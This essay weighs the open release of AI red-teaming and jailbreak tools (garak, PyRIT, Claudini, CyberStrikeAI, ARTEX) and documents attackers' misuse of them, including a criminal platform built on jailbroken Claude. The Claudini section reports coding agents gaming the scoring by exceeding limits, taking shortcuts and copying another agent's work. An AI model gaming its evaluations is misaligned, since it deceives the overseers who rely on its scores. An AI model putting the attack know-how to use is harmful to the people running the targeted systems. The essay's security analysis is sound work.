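NVIDIA's *garak* aims to "lift the LLM security poverty line", according to the project's website. Microsoft (2024) likewise argued, when it launched PyRIT, that sharing red-teaming resources across the industry "raises all boats". The idea is that most organizations putting AI into their products cannot afford a team like Microsoft's, with specialists in security, machine learning and responsible AI.

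This is the most convincing part of the case. A company with a few engineers can run garak without first reading the literature on jailbreaks. Other projects reduce the work further. *BlackIce* (2025), for instance, bundles red-teaming tools into one package so that users do not have to set up an environment for them. The usage figures are weaker support than they look, because Promptfoo's totals cover the whole program, including its ordinary quality tests, and teams at Fortune 500 companies are not usually short of money. The totals also do not show how many weaknesses anyone found and fixed.

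A small team is also poorly placed to notice when a tool is wrong. In *AVISE*, Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (2026) compared existing tools before presenting their own. Citing an earlier study, they criticized garak for a high margin of error and heavy reliance on fixed sets of attacks, and PyRIT for low success rates in single-turn attacks. These criticisms may not fully apply to current versions. But a team that adopted a tool because it had no specialist might not know, as a specialist would, to distrust a clean report from an outdated probe.

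Anyone can run the same version of the open-source code, which makes the procedure more repeatable than the results. When Microsoft launched PyRIT, it warned that identical inputs can produce different outputs because of randomness in the model and in the application around it. Judging whether an attack succeeded adds more uncertainty. *AMT-X* (2026) points out that both garak and PyRIT leave this to generic scorers that use a single judge.

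Lempinen and colleagues measured how much one AI judge's accuracy can vary. They ran 25 jailbreak tests on each of nine open-weight models in two versions, using the same judge, and checked its verdicts by hand. The judge was right in 92% of cases in one version and 79% in the other. In the less accurate version, 44 of the 60 replies it flagged as harmful were not. Small samples add to the uncertainty. When the judge counted two successful attacks out of 25 on one model, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 25%. The researchers published the full test reports, so others can check the verdicts without rerunning the tests. Repeating a test is even harder with Promptfoo, because the company could change the attacker models on its servers without changing the user's copy of the code.

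The makers can also argue that they give away nothing new when they include attacks that are already public. This is true of the well-known jailbreaks in Microsoft's first release of PyRIT. But the paper that describes PyRIT, by Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024), presents it as a way to find "novel harms, risks, and jailbreaks". If PyRIT does this well, it offers attackers more than the old jailbreaks that came with it.

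Lempinen and colleagues go further and argue that withholding tools would favor attackers. They concede that criminals can use a tool like theirs to look for weaknesses in deployed systems. But they argue that if researchers stopped publishing such tools, security would stagnate and only malicious actors would have sophisticated ones. The result, they say, would be less secure systems, more costly incidents and more power for whoever held the tools.

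The argument depends on attackers being able to build or obtain good tools without help. That is probably true of well-funded groups, but they also gain the least from a public release. The argument leaves out the people who gain most, those who could not have built the tool themselves. It also leaves out defenders who build tools and keep them private, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red. If publication stopped, large developers would still have their own tools while smaller companies would lose theirs, so the argument again depends on the point about small teams. It also covers only publishing and not publishing, although a tool's makers could instead restrict access to some of its parts. Lempinen and colleagues recommend telling a vendor about a weakness before publishing it, but this safeguard governs what honest users do with their findings and has no effect on who runs the tool.

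### What packaging adds

A tool made entirely of old techniques can still help an attacker by reducing the skill and time an attack needs. This is the packaging objection, and the makers' own advertising supports it. In one exercise on a Copilot system, Microsoft used PyRIT to generate several thousand malicious prompts and score the replies in hours instead of weeks. After a test on a demonstration chatbot, Promptfoo claimed to do in minutes what takes hours by hand, against targets whose internals the user cannot see. A company that advertises such time savings to defenders cannot easily maintain that its tool would save attackers no time.

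These frameworks may well save attackers less work than they save defenders. A defender has to cover many kinds of harm, score thousands of replies and write a report that a manager can act on, and much of the software in the frameworks exists for those jobs. Someone who wants a single forbidden answer needs none of it. The frameworks save more work for an attacker who needs many successes or has to search for a long time to get one.

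The AVISE experiment gives some idea of what automation adds to a published technique. Lempinen and colleagues took 25 conversation scripts from an earlier paper on a multi-turn jailbreak. They ran the scripts both exactly as written and with an attacker model adapting each message to the target's previous reply. By their manual count, the fixed scripts succeeded in 19 of 225 conversations, or 8%, and the adapted ones in 108, or 48%. (The paper's text gives slightly lower figures, 7% and 47%.) The fixed scripts failed largely because the targets' replies took the conversation in directions the scripts did not cover.

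The attacks worked almost six times as often with the tool, even though it was built on scripts that were already public, which is evidence against the "nothing new" argument. A patient person could have achieved some of that gain without the tool by adapting a script while reading the replies. The experiment had no human attackers, so it cannot show how much of the gain required automation and how much a person could have achieved more slowly. The gain also depended on the target. Against the two most robust models, the adapted attacks succeeded in only two and three of 25 conversations.

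*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) cites a comparison that did include people, from a study that two of the three helped write. In 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 participants across 30 hacking challenges, automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. The participants presumably chose whether to automate, and the more skilled ones may have been more likely to do so, in which case the gap overstates what automation contributed.

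Using the frameworks has so far taken some skill, which weakens the objection. Dheekonda and colleagues note that garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo all require users to write code or configuration files and interpret the output. PyRIT users also have to know which attack suits which target. Many people who might misuse a packaged tool could not have done all this.

### When an agent runs the tools

Dheekonda and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode set out to remove that barrier. The company has built an AI agent that carries out red-teaming. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and the agent picks the attacks, writes the scripts, runs them and sorts the results. It draws on a library of more than 45 attack methods and 450 ways of altering a prompt, some of them taken from PyRIT.

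The researchers tested the agent on Llama Scout, an open-weight model from Meta. The operator gave the agent 68 goals, covering harmful content and biased output, and wrote no code. Another open-weight model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged whether they had worked. The system ran 674 attacks in about three hours, with 7,727 trials in total, and the researchers report an attack success rate of about 85%.

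That figure is probably too high, and about 60% is a safer reading. The paper never defines the figure, but it matches the 573 results that the system logged as "findings", out of 674 attacks. The system classified only 401 attacks (59.5%) as full jailbreaks and another 20 as partial ones, while the other 253 ended in refusals. Full and partial jailbreaks total 421, so at least 152 of the 573 findings must have been refusals. The system rated exactly 152 findings as low severity, which suggests that the headline rate counts weak or failed attempts as successes.

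Even that number depends on an AI judge. The researchers acknowledge that such judges can mistake partial compliance for a full jailbreak, and their platform lets people correct the verdicts, but they do not report that anyone checked these results. They also do not say how many of the 68 goals the system achieved at least once, which would matter more to an attacker than the average. The paper's sample instruction to the agent names a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, but the results cover only Llama Scout. The subtitle's claim that work shrinks from weeks to hours is based on the company's experience, since no human team did the same job for comparison.

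The success rate matters less to the packaging objection than how much the operator had to know. An ordinary framework saves work for someone who already understands attacks. When an agent runs the framework, the user can start from a goal and let the software choose the method. The researchers present this as a benefit for compliance officers, managers and other non-specialists, but it would help an unskilled attacker in the same way.

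However, agents also weaken the objection. If an agent can operate a framework, it may also be able to write a serviceable substitute from published papers, in which case withholding the framework would do little to hinder an attacker. The effect of a release would depend on how much better an agent performs with the framework than without it. The Llama Scout study does not measure this, because its agent always had Dreadnode's library. The closest evidence comes from Kurakin and colleagues, who found that a strategy library helped a weak attacker far more than a strong one. The comparison is loose, because a collection of strategies is not a software framework. But if frameworks behave similarly, they should give attackers less uplift as freely available models improve.

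Dreadnode has some control over its users that the makers of garak and PyRIT lack. Its development kit is open source and it has published the code of its red-teaming agent, but the researchers say that operators need access to the company's platform to use the agent, so the company can refuse a customer or close an account. That control would last only until someone connected a general-purpose agent to one of the open frameworks, and no license prevents that.

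### Why misuse would be hard to detect

An attacker using garak on a chatbot sends the same prompts as a developer testing it. The company hosting the model sees the messages and the account that sent them, but usually cannot see which software wrote them or why they were sent. A prompt that matches one of garak's probes proves little, since anyone can copy it from the public code. OpenRouter's approval rule is partly a response to this problem. OpenRouter can avoid flagging legitimate testers whose traffic looks hostile by asking customers to explain their purpose in advance.

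An attacker may never run the tool against the target itself. They can develop a jailbreak on a surrogate model and paste the prompt into a commercial product by hand, in which case the product's logs would contain one odd message and no sign of automation.

Intrusions into computer networks tend to leave more evidence than jailbreaks, which often leave only a conversation that the host may delete or never read. After an intrusion, investigators can often recover the attacker's programs or recognize a tool from the way it probes a server, and attackers' use of CyberStrikeAI, an open network-attack tool, has been documented. NVIDIA compares garak to nmap and Metasploit, network-security programs that both testers and intruders have used for years.

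The makers can see little of what users do with the downloaded code. Promptfoo's makers can see the most, because tests that run on its servers reveal the application's stated purpose and an email address, though the address does not establish who someone is. The program also sends back usage data, which covers the types of test people run but not the prompts or replies, and users can switch it off. Since much misuse could go unseen, a lack of reported cases would be weak evidence that attackers don't use these tools.

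## Claudini, a system in which AI agents write new attack algorithms

Dreadnode's agent picks from attacks that people have already written. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write new ones. In the first version of the experiment, published in March, they gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, more than 30 published attack methods, a scoring script and a fixed computing budget, and told it to keep designing better methods. Its best algorithms beat all the methods it was given on both of the paper's main tests. The researchers released all the attacks and code, whereas OpenAI keeps its attack model GPT-Red internal. The experiment is relevant to both decisions because hiding an attack algorithm achieves little if an agent can write an equivalent one.

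### The research loop

The researchers call the procedure autoresearch, the name of a project that Andrej Karpathy published the same month. A coding agent edits a program, runs it, and keeps or discards the change depending on a score. Claudini applies this to attack generators, in a repeating cycle:

1. The agent reads its notes on earlier attempts, the library and the scores so far.
2. It designs a new algorithm and writes it as a working program.
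3. A fixed script runs the program against a target model and measures how close it came to forcing a chosen output.
4. The agent saves the program and records the main idea and what to try next.

The agent is not allowed to change the target model, the length of the attack text or the computing budget, so a better score should mean a better algorithm. The library contains 33 methods from 2019 to 2026, including the greedy coordinate gradient search from 2023. Some methods had parts that were useful only for jailbreaking, and the researchers removed most of those parts so they could compare all the methods on one task.

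Panfilov and colleagues think white-box attacks are particularly easy to automate because the existing methods give an agent a strong start and every run returns a detailed numerical score. Attacks that work through conversation usually depend on an AI judge, which makes mistakes.

Claude wrote 189 versions in one run and 124 in another. Most only changed the settings of an earlier version. The larger gains came mainly from merging ideas from two or more published methods, and the most original additions helped a stuck search start moving again. The researchers saw no fundamentally new algorithm among the versions. They suspect their setup may be partly responsible, since the agent could test only complete attacks, while a human researcher would also try half-formed ideas. They treat the results as a lower bound on what agents can do.

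### Two versions of the results

The main tests used two open-weight models meant for defense. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B is a safety classifier from OpenAI. An attack on it succeeds when it labels a dangerous chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear request harmless. Meta-SecAlign-70B is a version of Meta's Llama 3 with extra training against prompt injection. To attack it, the attacker hides an instruction in a document, and the attack succeeds when the model prints one harmless word instead of doing what the user asked.

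Panfilov and colleagues have revised the paper since March, and the figures differ between versions. The table gives attack success rates as the share of test cases.

| Version | Target | Best agent-written algorithm | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 40% | 10% or less |
| March 2026 | Meta-SecAlign-70B | 100% | 56% |
| November 2026 | GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 80% | Less than 50% |
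| November 2026 | Meta-SecAlign-70B | 100% | 82% |

In March the agent's best algorithm succeeded against the classifier at least four times as often as any earlier method, but the November figures show only that it succeeded more than 1.6 times as often. On Meta-SecAlign-70B its lead shrank from 44 percentage points to 18. The published methods evidently could do better than the first version suggested. The 82% figure comes from an earlier method with automatically tuned settings, and the researchers now urge anyone proposing a new attack to compare it with tuned versions of existing methods.

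A tuned version of the 2023 search beat every Claude-written algorithm in the comparison when the task was to make the older Llama-2-7B print random strings.

A classifier of this kind normally screens messages for another model, and an attacker would still need that model to comply. So the 80% also doesn't measure how often an attacker would get dangerous help.

The first version of the paper used only Claude Code, but the revised one compares several agents. Algorithms written by Claude Opus 4.6 and by Kimi K2.6, from a family of open-weight models, both reached 100% on Meta-SecAlign-70B, while the one by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 92%. On the smaller 8-billion-parameter version, Kimi's best algorithm reached 92% and Claude's reached 84%. A fourth agent, GLM-5.1, failed to beat the best tuned method on the random-string task, so not every capable agent can improve on existing attacks. The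 developers of Claude, Kimi and GPT have since released stronger models.

### What transferred to Meta-SecAlign

For the classifier test, Claude developed its algorithms directly on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B. For Meta-SecAlign-70B, the agents worked only with three small surrogate models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, and their task was to make these models print random strings. The researchers then ran the finished algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, using its weights to build an attack text for each of 50 test cases.

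So the algorithm transferred without the attack texts having to. The first version's summary says that attacks optimized on surrogates "transfer directly to held-out models", which could be read to mean that a text built on Qwen hijacked Meta-SecAlign. That would have been far more alarming, since Hofer and colleagues found that texts built on a small surrogate rarely worked on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Claudini gives no reason to revise that finding.

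A search program that an agent developed using small, unrelated models also worked against a model ten times their size that had been specially trained to resist such attacks. So anyone who has the program can probably use it against the next open-weight model without redesigning it.

### The case for releasing everything

Panfilov and colleagues published the attacks their agents found, working versions of the earlier methods, the evaluation code and the instructions for running the agent loop. They accept that malicious users could benefit but see limited potential for serious misuse, because they think the results are not a "step change in jailbreak strength" and the algorithms need white-box access to the target model. They also argue that the weaknesses exist whether or not anyone publishes them, so secrecy helps only the attackers who would have found them anyway.

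The Claudini paper also argues that defenders should use the loop, and that any new defense should have to survive attacks from a research agent before anyone believes its claims. At least one team has done this. For *Heads of Security* (2026), a paper on a defense against prompt injection, researchers ran Claudini's loop with GPT-5.6-Sol as the agent and told it to break their own system. They gave it methods from the Claudini release to start from, and the successful line of work descended from an algorithm Kimi had written. The release clearly saved these defenders some work that it would also save an attacker.

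The white-box requirement is the most important of the stated reasons, but how reassuring it is depends on the target. Someone running an open-weight chatbot on their own computer gains little from Claudini, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. The risk is more serious when the open-weight model is inside another company's product. The attacker cannot alter the company's copy but can download an identical one, develop the attack on it in private and send the result to the product. Because both copies are the same model, this removes most of the uncertainty about whether the attack will transfer. Both models in the main tests suit this kind of use, one for screening messages and the other for handling untrusted documents.

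The published success rates probably overstate the danger to such a product. Panfilov and colleagues fed their attacks to the model as tokens, and some of them no longer convert back into the same tokens once written out as text. An attacker who can only send text could not use those attacks. The company may also have added instructions that the attacker cannot see. *Heads of Security* used a more realistic test, turning each attack into text before checking whether it worked.

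Promptfoo's *Autoresearch Adversarial Algorithm Discovery* lists both models as vulnerable, but under Promptfoo's own identifier rather than one from CVE, the public catalog of software flaws. A company that runs these models would miss the entry if its security team watches only CVE.

Claudini's algorithms need the target's weights, so hosted products are safer from them. But agents can also develop attacks without the weights if they have some other score to improve. In *AutoRISE* (2026), a coding agent rewrites a jailbreak program while three AI judges score the targets' replies. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) applied autoresearch to production agents, with judges deciding whether the attacks had worked. Its final test tried one attack on each new case, with no further search.

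The researchers' point about white-box access therefore holds for the algorithms they released but not for autoresearch in general. But withholding Claudini would not have kept the general idea secret, because *AutoRISE* builds on Karpathy's public project.

### Can agents regenerate withheld code?

In 2023, Zou and colleagues asserted that any dedicated team would have discovered their attack. Claudini comes closer to testing such a claim, because Claude and Kimi arrived at essentially the same algorithm, with slightly different settings, in runs that the researchers describe as independent. If the researchers had released the library and the loop but withheld that algorithm, someone with a similar agent could quite possibly have recovered it.

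This does not show that agents can regenerate a withheld tool from published papers, because Claudini's agents started with working code in a common format. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can write working code from a paper. One agent in their system reads a paper on a jailbreak method and plans a program, another writes it, and a third checks it against the plan. The system produced working versions of 30 attacks in an average of 28 minutes each. Their success rates were on average 5.7 percentage points above or below the published ones.

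The agents could also consult the original researchers' code for 22 of those attacks, but they rebuilt the other eight from the papers alone. In the individual results, the attacks rebuilt without code averaged about 4.5 points below the published rates, while those with code available averaged about 2 points above. By that measure, withholding the code made only a modest difference.

Fang and colleagues found a larger gap when they rebuilt five attacks with and without the original code. The average success rate was 86.3% with the code and 66.5% without it. They picked some of the five because those had shown the largest gains, so the 20-point gap probably overstates the usual effect. The gap was about five points for an attack that is little more than a prompt template and almost 49 for an elaborate multi-turn attack. The details missing from the papers were mostly defaults and other small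 choices.

The 30 rebuilt attacks had an average success rate of 74.5% on GPT-4o and 29.5% on the newer GPT-5.1. Some failed completely on GPT-5.1, but one succeeded on 94% of requests. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their system may lower the barrier to misuse by making known jailbreaks easier to reproduce and run at scale.

Withholding code therefore hinders attackers, mainly when the attack is complicated and the paper is vague. A detailed paper on a simple attack gives attackers nearly everything they need. It is uncertain whether this holds for white-box methods, because none of the 30 rebuilt attacks were white-box. Neither experiment had agents rebuild a whole library from papers and then improve on it, as an attacker would have had to do if Panfilov and colleagues had withheld their code.

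The argument also holds only if someone has published a description to work from. It does not apply to a trained attack model such as GPT-Red, because copying one requires a training run as well as a program.

If an attacker's agent can rebuild a withheld tool in half an hour, so can a defender's, and publishing the code gives honest users little they couldn't have built themselves. The easier a tool is to rebuild, the less its release helps either attackers or defenders. Defenders would still benefit from a shared version, because tests of different defenses are hard to compare when every team has rebuilt the attacks slightly differently.

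### What the experiment took

Claudini cost little to run. Panfilov and colleagues used ordinary subscriptions, paying $200 for Claude Code, $100 for OpenAI's Codex and $20 for OpenCode, the service that ran Kimi. Each run also used five A100 chips, an older type of data-center processor. The GPT-5.5 run on random strings consumed 260 million tokens. At about 19 minutes per experiment, its budget of 100 experiments would take about 32 hours. At an illustrative rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the five chips would cost about $320. Attacking a 70-billion-parameter model takes more powerful hardware, and the researchers used newer B200 chips for those tests.

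These sums leave out the labor of building the library, which would be harder for someone starting from nothing to replace. The agents mainly combined published methods, so the library supplied most of the ideas as well as the code. Its tidiness probably helped too. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini et al., 2025) found that its best group of agents could break 87% of defenses written like homework exercises but only 37% of real ones. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, but Claudini's agents also had the easier kind of task, with code in one format and a single score to improve. Anyone can now download that setup, which may help an attacker more than the algorithms themselves.

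The agents also needed supervision. After about 95 versions in one classifier run, Claude had run out of legitimate improvements and began to exploit the scoring, for example by exceeding the length limit. Its scores rose sharply, but the new versions did not work well on fresh test cases. GPT-5.5 found an unintended shortcut within eight attempts, and the researchers told it not to use the shortcut. In another run, the researchers gave Codex only the 2023 method to start from. Codex found that a Claude agent was using the same chips, looked at its solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point.

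Catching these problems took expertise, but an attacker might not need to catch them all. Most of the rules the agents broke were meant to make the comparison between algorithms fair. An attacker only wants to know whether an attack works on the target, which is usually easy to check. The released instructions require little more from the operator than a run name and a goal, although someone still has to set up the chips and software.

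Defenders need more skill because they have to tell whether an attack failed because the defense is strong or because the agent searched badly. The *Heads of Security* researchers fixed the model, the computing budget, the development cases and the definition of success before starting their agent, so that it could not succeed by changing the test. They also asked it to keep trying different kinds of algorithm instead of tuning one, and they withheld 100 test cases from it until they had chosen the final attack.

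## CyberStrikeAI, an open tool withdrawn after attackers used it

CyberStrikeAI attacks computer networks, not AI models. It is a useful comparison because investigators have documented its misuse, which is rare for tools that attack models. When Panfilov and colleagues released Claudini, they could only predict that its potential for serious harm was limited. Investigators had connected CyberStrikeAI to several break-ins by the time its owner took it down, about a year after it became public.

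### From release to withdrawal

Penetration testers break into a network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before an intruder does. CyberStrikeAI automates much of that work by connecting a general-purpose language model to more than 100 security tools. Users can choose among several models, describe a target in ordinary language, and receive a structured report (Veloso, 2026, *ThreatBook acquires CyberStrikeAI in red team push*).

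Team Cymru, a company that monitors internet traffic, reports in *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* that a developer in China published the first CyberStrikeAI code on GitHub on November 8, 2025. The project page carried a warning to use the program only on systems that the user owned or had explicit authorization to test. The licenses of garak and PyRIT include no such warning, though one would not stop people who intended to ignore it.

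ThreatBook, a Chinese cybersecurity company, announced in its *News Releases* on September 30, 2026 that it had bought the project. By its count, more than 2,300 networks were then running the tool. Veloso reports that the company promised to keep the open version, add controls against misuse and sell a separate edition to businesses. Its chief executive, Xue Feng, argued that such capabilities should not belong only to criminals, state-backed hackers and saboteurs. Lempinen and colleagues had made much the same argument for publishing tools that test models.

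Eight weeks later, on November 26, ThreatBook announced that it had permanently removed the open version from GitHub and similar sites because attackers worldwide were increasingly using AI penetration-testing tools, including CyberStrikeAI. Only verified enterprises can get the closed edition that replaces it. At about the same time, cybersecurity agencies in Italy and Switzerland warned of automated attacks using CyberStrikeAI and similar tools, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026).

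The stated reason is believable but probably incomplete. Team Cymru had connected the tool to an attacker months before the purchase, and ThreatBook acknowledged the risk of misuse when it bought the project. The withdrawal also suited ThreatBook's business, because a free version would have competed with RedAgents, the product it launched on October 16, which includes the closed edition. Anyone with the open code could have deleted the promised controls.

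### What investigators saw

In early 2026, Amazon reported that an unsophisticated hacker had used commercial AI services to break into about 600 Fortinet firewalls (CRN, *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says*). Team Cymru found CyberStrikeAI running on a related server, whose address Amazon had shared, and found traffic between that server and Fortinet firewalls. The attacker therefore very likely had the tool, but this does not establish which of the break-ins, if any, involved it.

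Team Cymru saw 21 internet addresses running CyberStrikeAI between January 20 and February 26, many of them in China, Singapore and Hong Kong. A legitimate tester's server looks the same from outside, so the count doesn't show how many of the users were attackers. The company also suspects that the developer has ties to the Chinese government, partly because of an award from a vulnerability database that China's Ministry of State Security oversees. Even if the company is right, those ties are little evidence of who used the program, because anyone could download it.

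The security company Kaspersky described a clearer case in November. Attackers had targeted educational organizations in several African and Latin American countries and used CyberStrikeAI once they were inside. The Hacker News reports that the tool helped them get from reconnaissance to full control of a domain, the system through which an organization manages its computers and accounts.

On December 1, five days after the withdrawal, Microsoft published timings from a break-in at an internet service provider (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026, *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems*). The company connected the break-in to a copy of CyberStrikeAI that the attackers ran themselves. According to ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026), the intruders were querying subscriber records within seven minutes and had planted remote-control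 programs on three more servers within 13. When the servers could not connect directly to the outside, the operation built an internal relay within minutes.

Microsoft says AI assisted parts of this work, but it does not call the operation fully autonomous. Microsoft saw the same patterns in seven other intrusions, whose victims included a government body, a national rail operator and two universities. These patterns are weaker evidence that CyberStrikeAI was used than a copy of the program would be, because other tools of this kind work in similar ways.

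Some claims about how much the tools help attackers go further than these observations. Italy's national incident-response team said that autonomous agents let attackers, "even those with little structure", operate with an effectiveness and scale that are hard to achieve with human operators alone. Geller (2026) reports in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* that CrowdStrike, another security company, expects low-skilled hackers to become much more dangerous over the next 12 months. These organizations see many intrusions, so their judgment deserves some weight. But they are describing a whole class of tools, and CrowdStrike also sells protection against the attacks it predicts.

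The thirteen-minute figure alone doesn't show how much CyberStrikeAI sped up the attack. A skilled intruder with prepared scripts can also move quickly, so an investigator would need to know how long the same people would have taken without the tool. Amazon's account of the firewall campaign is more informative about skill. When the attacker met a well-defended network, they gave up and looked for an easier one. Moses, speaking for Amazon, concluded that the advantage lay in "AI-augmented efficiency and scale, not in deeper technical skill". This conclusion covered the attacker's use of AI in general, and CyberStrikeAI was at most one part of that.

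### What else the attackers could have used

The firewall attacker had many alternatives to CyberStrikeAI and used several of them. According to CRN, the attacker used Meterpreter, part of the free Metasploit framework, and other open-source tools, and tried to exploit known flaws in backup software. Most of what CyberStrikeAI can do to a network comes from conventional security tools like these. CyberStrikeAI adds software that lets a language model choose among them and run them in sequence.

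Other free programs do that too. The Italian and Swiss warnings also covered ARTEX, CAIRN, PentAGI and DeepSeek Harness. An attacker who could not get CyberStrikeAI in the autumn of 2026 would probably have lost only the time it took to learn one of the others.

The software around a model can still make a large difference. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test in which the consulting firm Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a live network. Only Claude Mythos finished. A cheap harness, the software that runs a model as an agent, then closed the gap between the models. A tool such as CyberStrikeAI may therefore give real help to someone with a mediocre model, as the strategy library did in Kurakin and colleagues' experiments. But if a harness is cheap to make, withholding one version will delay that person only briefly.

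Each developer of such a tool can truthfully say that attackers would manage without it, because others exist. If all developers reason this way, attackers end up with a wide choice of free programs. Together these programs may help attackers a lot, even though removing any one of them would change little. The Italian warning was about this combined effect, but ThreatBook could withdraw only its own tool.

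### What happened to the copies

Before its removal, CyberStrikeAI had more than 1,300 forks (copies kept in other users' accounts) and 7,400 stars on GitHub. The Hacker News took these figures from an archived page dated October 10, so the final numbers may have been higher. Deleting a public GitHub project leaves other people's forks in place, and The Hacker News found independent forks still online after the withdrawal. ThreatBook advised people to be wary of them. The fork count excludes anyone who downloaded the code without forking it.

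As of early December, it is too soon to tell whether attackers are using CyberStrikeAI less. There is a longer record for ARTEX, a similar tool that its developer withdrew on October 8. Each ARTEX user runs a web console on their own server, and all the consoles have the same icon, so researchers can find the exposed ones by scanning the internet. The security company Intezer counted 8,427 of them between June 1 and November 24. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that 90% of those consoles first appeared after the developer removed the code.

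The number of new consoles rose from fewer than ten a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the removal. Somebody posted an English translation of ARTEX the day the original disappeared. By November 24 the translation had more than 6,900 forks, about five times as many as CyberStrikeAI had in October.

These figures overstate the number of attackers. Many of the consoles belong to researchers and professional testers, and a console that moves to a new address counts twice. The median console was reachable for only eight days, so some users may have been trying the program out. The figures show that the withdrawal failed to stop the tool from spreading, but not that it caused the growth. The Hacker News says that "the opposite happened" of what the developer intended, but security companies had already tied ARTEX to state-aligned intrusions, and that publicity, together with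 the translation, could have attracted thousands of users anyway.

The removal did not stop serious misuse either. On October 17, nine days later, a group that CrowdStrike links to China began an espionage campaign using ARTEX against more than 200 organizations in 14 countries. Jones (2026) reports in *Agentic pen-testing tool employed in multiple espionage campaigns around the globe* that the targets included foreign ministries and that the group broke into telecom companies in the United States, the Philippines and Belgium. The group may well have had its copy before the developer withdrew the code.

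A withdrawal stops the original developer from improving the public version. This matters less here than for most software, which gradually stops being useful once abandoned. The owner of an old fork can connect a newer language model and get a stronger attacker without help from ThreatBook.

### The older argument over security tools

People argued about whether to publish such knowledge long before computers existed. In the 1850s, after the American locksmith Alfred Hobbs had publicly picked some of Britain's most trusted locks, he defended open discussion of their flaws, arguing that burglars already knew more than he could teach them. The argument reached computer security in 1993 with Bugtraq, a mailing list whose members practiced full disclosure, publishing the details of a flaw whether or not the vendor had fixed it. They complained that vendors ignored private reports. Vendors replied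 that disclosure helped attackers before customers could protect themselves, and coordinated disclosure became the usual compromise.

Tools raised a harder problem, because a scanner or an attack framework remains useful after any particular flaw is fixed. In 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that scanned networks for known weaknesses. Farmer lost his job at Silicon Graphics over it, but critics' fears of a wave of break-ins did not come true. In 2003 HD Moore released Metasploit, which packages working exploits. The security company Rapid7 bought it in 2009 and kept the open version. ThreatBook at first promised to keep CyberStrikeAI open too.

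Cobalt Strike is a commercial tool for simulating attacks. Its sellers vet buyers, but criminals used pirated copies for years. In 2023 its owner, Fortra, joined Microsoft and a health-sector group in getting a US court order against servers running those copies. Fortra reported in 2025 that the number of unauthorized copies in use had fallen by 80% over two years. So the owner of a leaked tool can sometimes suppress it, given money, lawyers and persistence. ThreatBook would find this harder, because an open-source license gives people the right to keep and share their copies, while the people using pirated Cobalt Strike had no license.

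Governments have tried export controls. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about 40 countries coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods, added systems for creating and operating "intrusion software" to its control list. Security researchers objected that the wording would also cover ordinary testing tools and reports of flaws sent abroad. The United States shelved its first draft rule, and in 2017 the member countries exempted vulnerability disclosure and incident response. The controls would have done little about CyberStrikeAI, because they do not apply to software already in the public domain and because China, where the tool came from, is not a member.

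This history does not settle whether it was right to release AI-driven tools openly. Defenders came to tolerate Metasploit partly because using it well took skill, and the agencies worry that AI agents supply that skill along with the tool.

### A platform built on jailbroken Claude

Trim, a Russian-speaking criminal, arrived at a similar product in a different way. On March 31, 2026, Trim posted a guide on a Russian-language forum describing six methods for jailbreaking Anthropic's Claude Opus. By June 21, Trim was offering AI Pentest Checker, a commercial platform for finding weaknesses in websites. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports these dates from research that the security company Cato Networks published in July.

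The platform combines a jailbroken Claude Opus 4.8 with the open-weight model GLM-5 and 14 conventional scanning tools. Trim claimed to have bought access to Claude from a reseller for $4 and advertised that the platform could produce a finished report on a website in under ten minutes. The first 50 testers could get free access keys.

Most of this comes from Trim's own posts, and a seller on a criminal forum has reason to exaggerate. Another forum user confirmed that the jailbreaks worked, but Mascellino names no victims. The case is better evidence that such a product is easy to assemble than that it did any harm. One person, without access to a withheld tool, apparently built a rough equivalent of part of CyberStrikeAI in under three months.

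Criminals took over CyberStrikeAI, which began as a tool for legitimate testers, whereas Trim built for criminals from the start. Trim also controls access more tightly than CyberStrikeAI's developer did, since customers need a key. But Trim depends on Anthropic, while the owner of a CyberStrikeAI fork does not have to depend on anyone. Anthropic can affect every customer of Trim's platform at once by closing the accounts behind the resold access or training the model to resist the six methods.

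That would weaken the platform but might not end it. The March guide recommended other models for requests that Claude still refused, including GLM-5, which Anthropic cannot patch. And if the June product worked as advertised, the published methods were still of some use against Claude nearly three months later.

The case also shows how an attack on a model can lead to an attack on a network. A jailbreak that gives one person one forbidden answer does limited damage. Trim built jailbreaks into a product that customers could use without understanding how the jailbreaks worked. An estimate of the uplift from a published jailbreak should therefore include what other people can build with it.

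### What carries over to attacks on models

Anyone who releases an attack generator for models should assume that publication is irreversible, since copies of ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI remained after their owners changed their minds. ThreatBook acquired CyberStrikeAI's name and future development but had no control over the copies other people already held, which suggests that a later buyer cannot undo an earlier decision to publish. The problem of alternatives also applies, since anyone releasing a new generator can point to earlier attacks, as Zou and colleagues did with hand-written jailbreaks.

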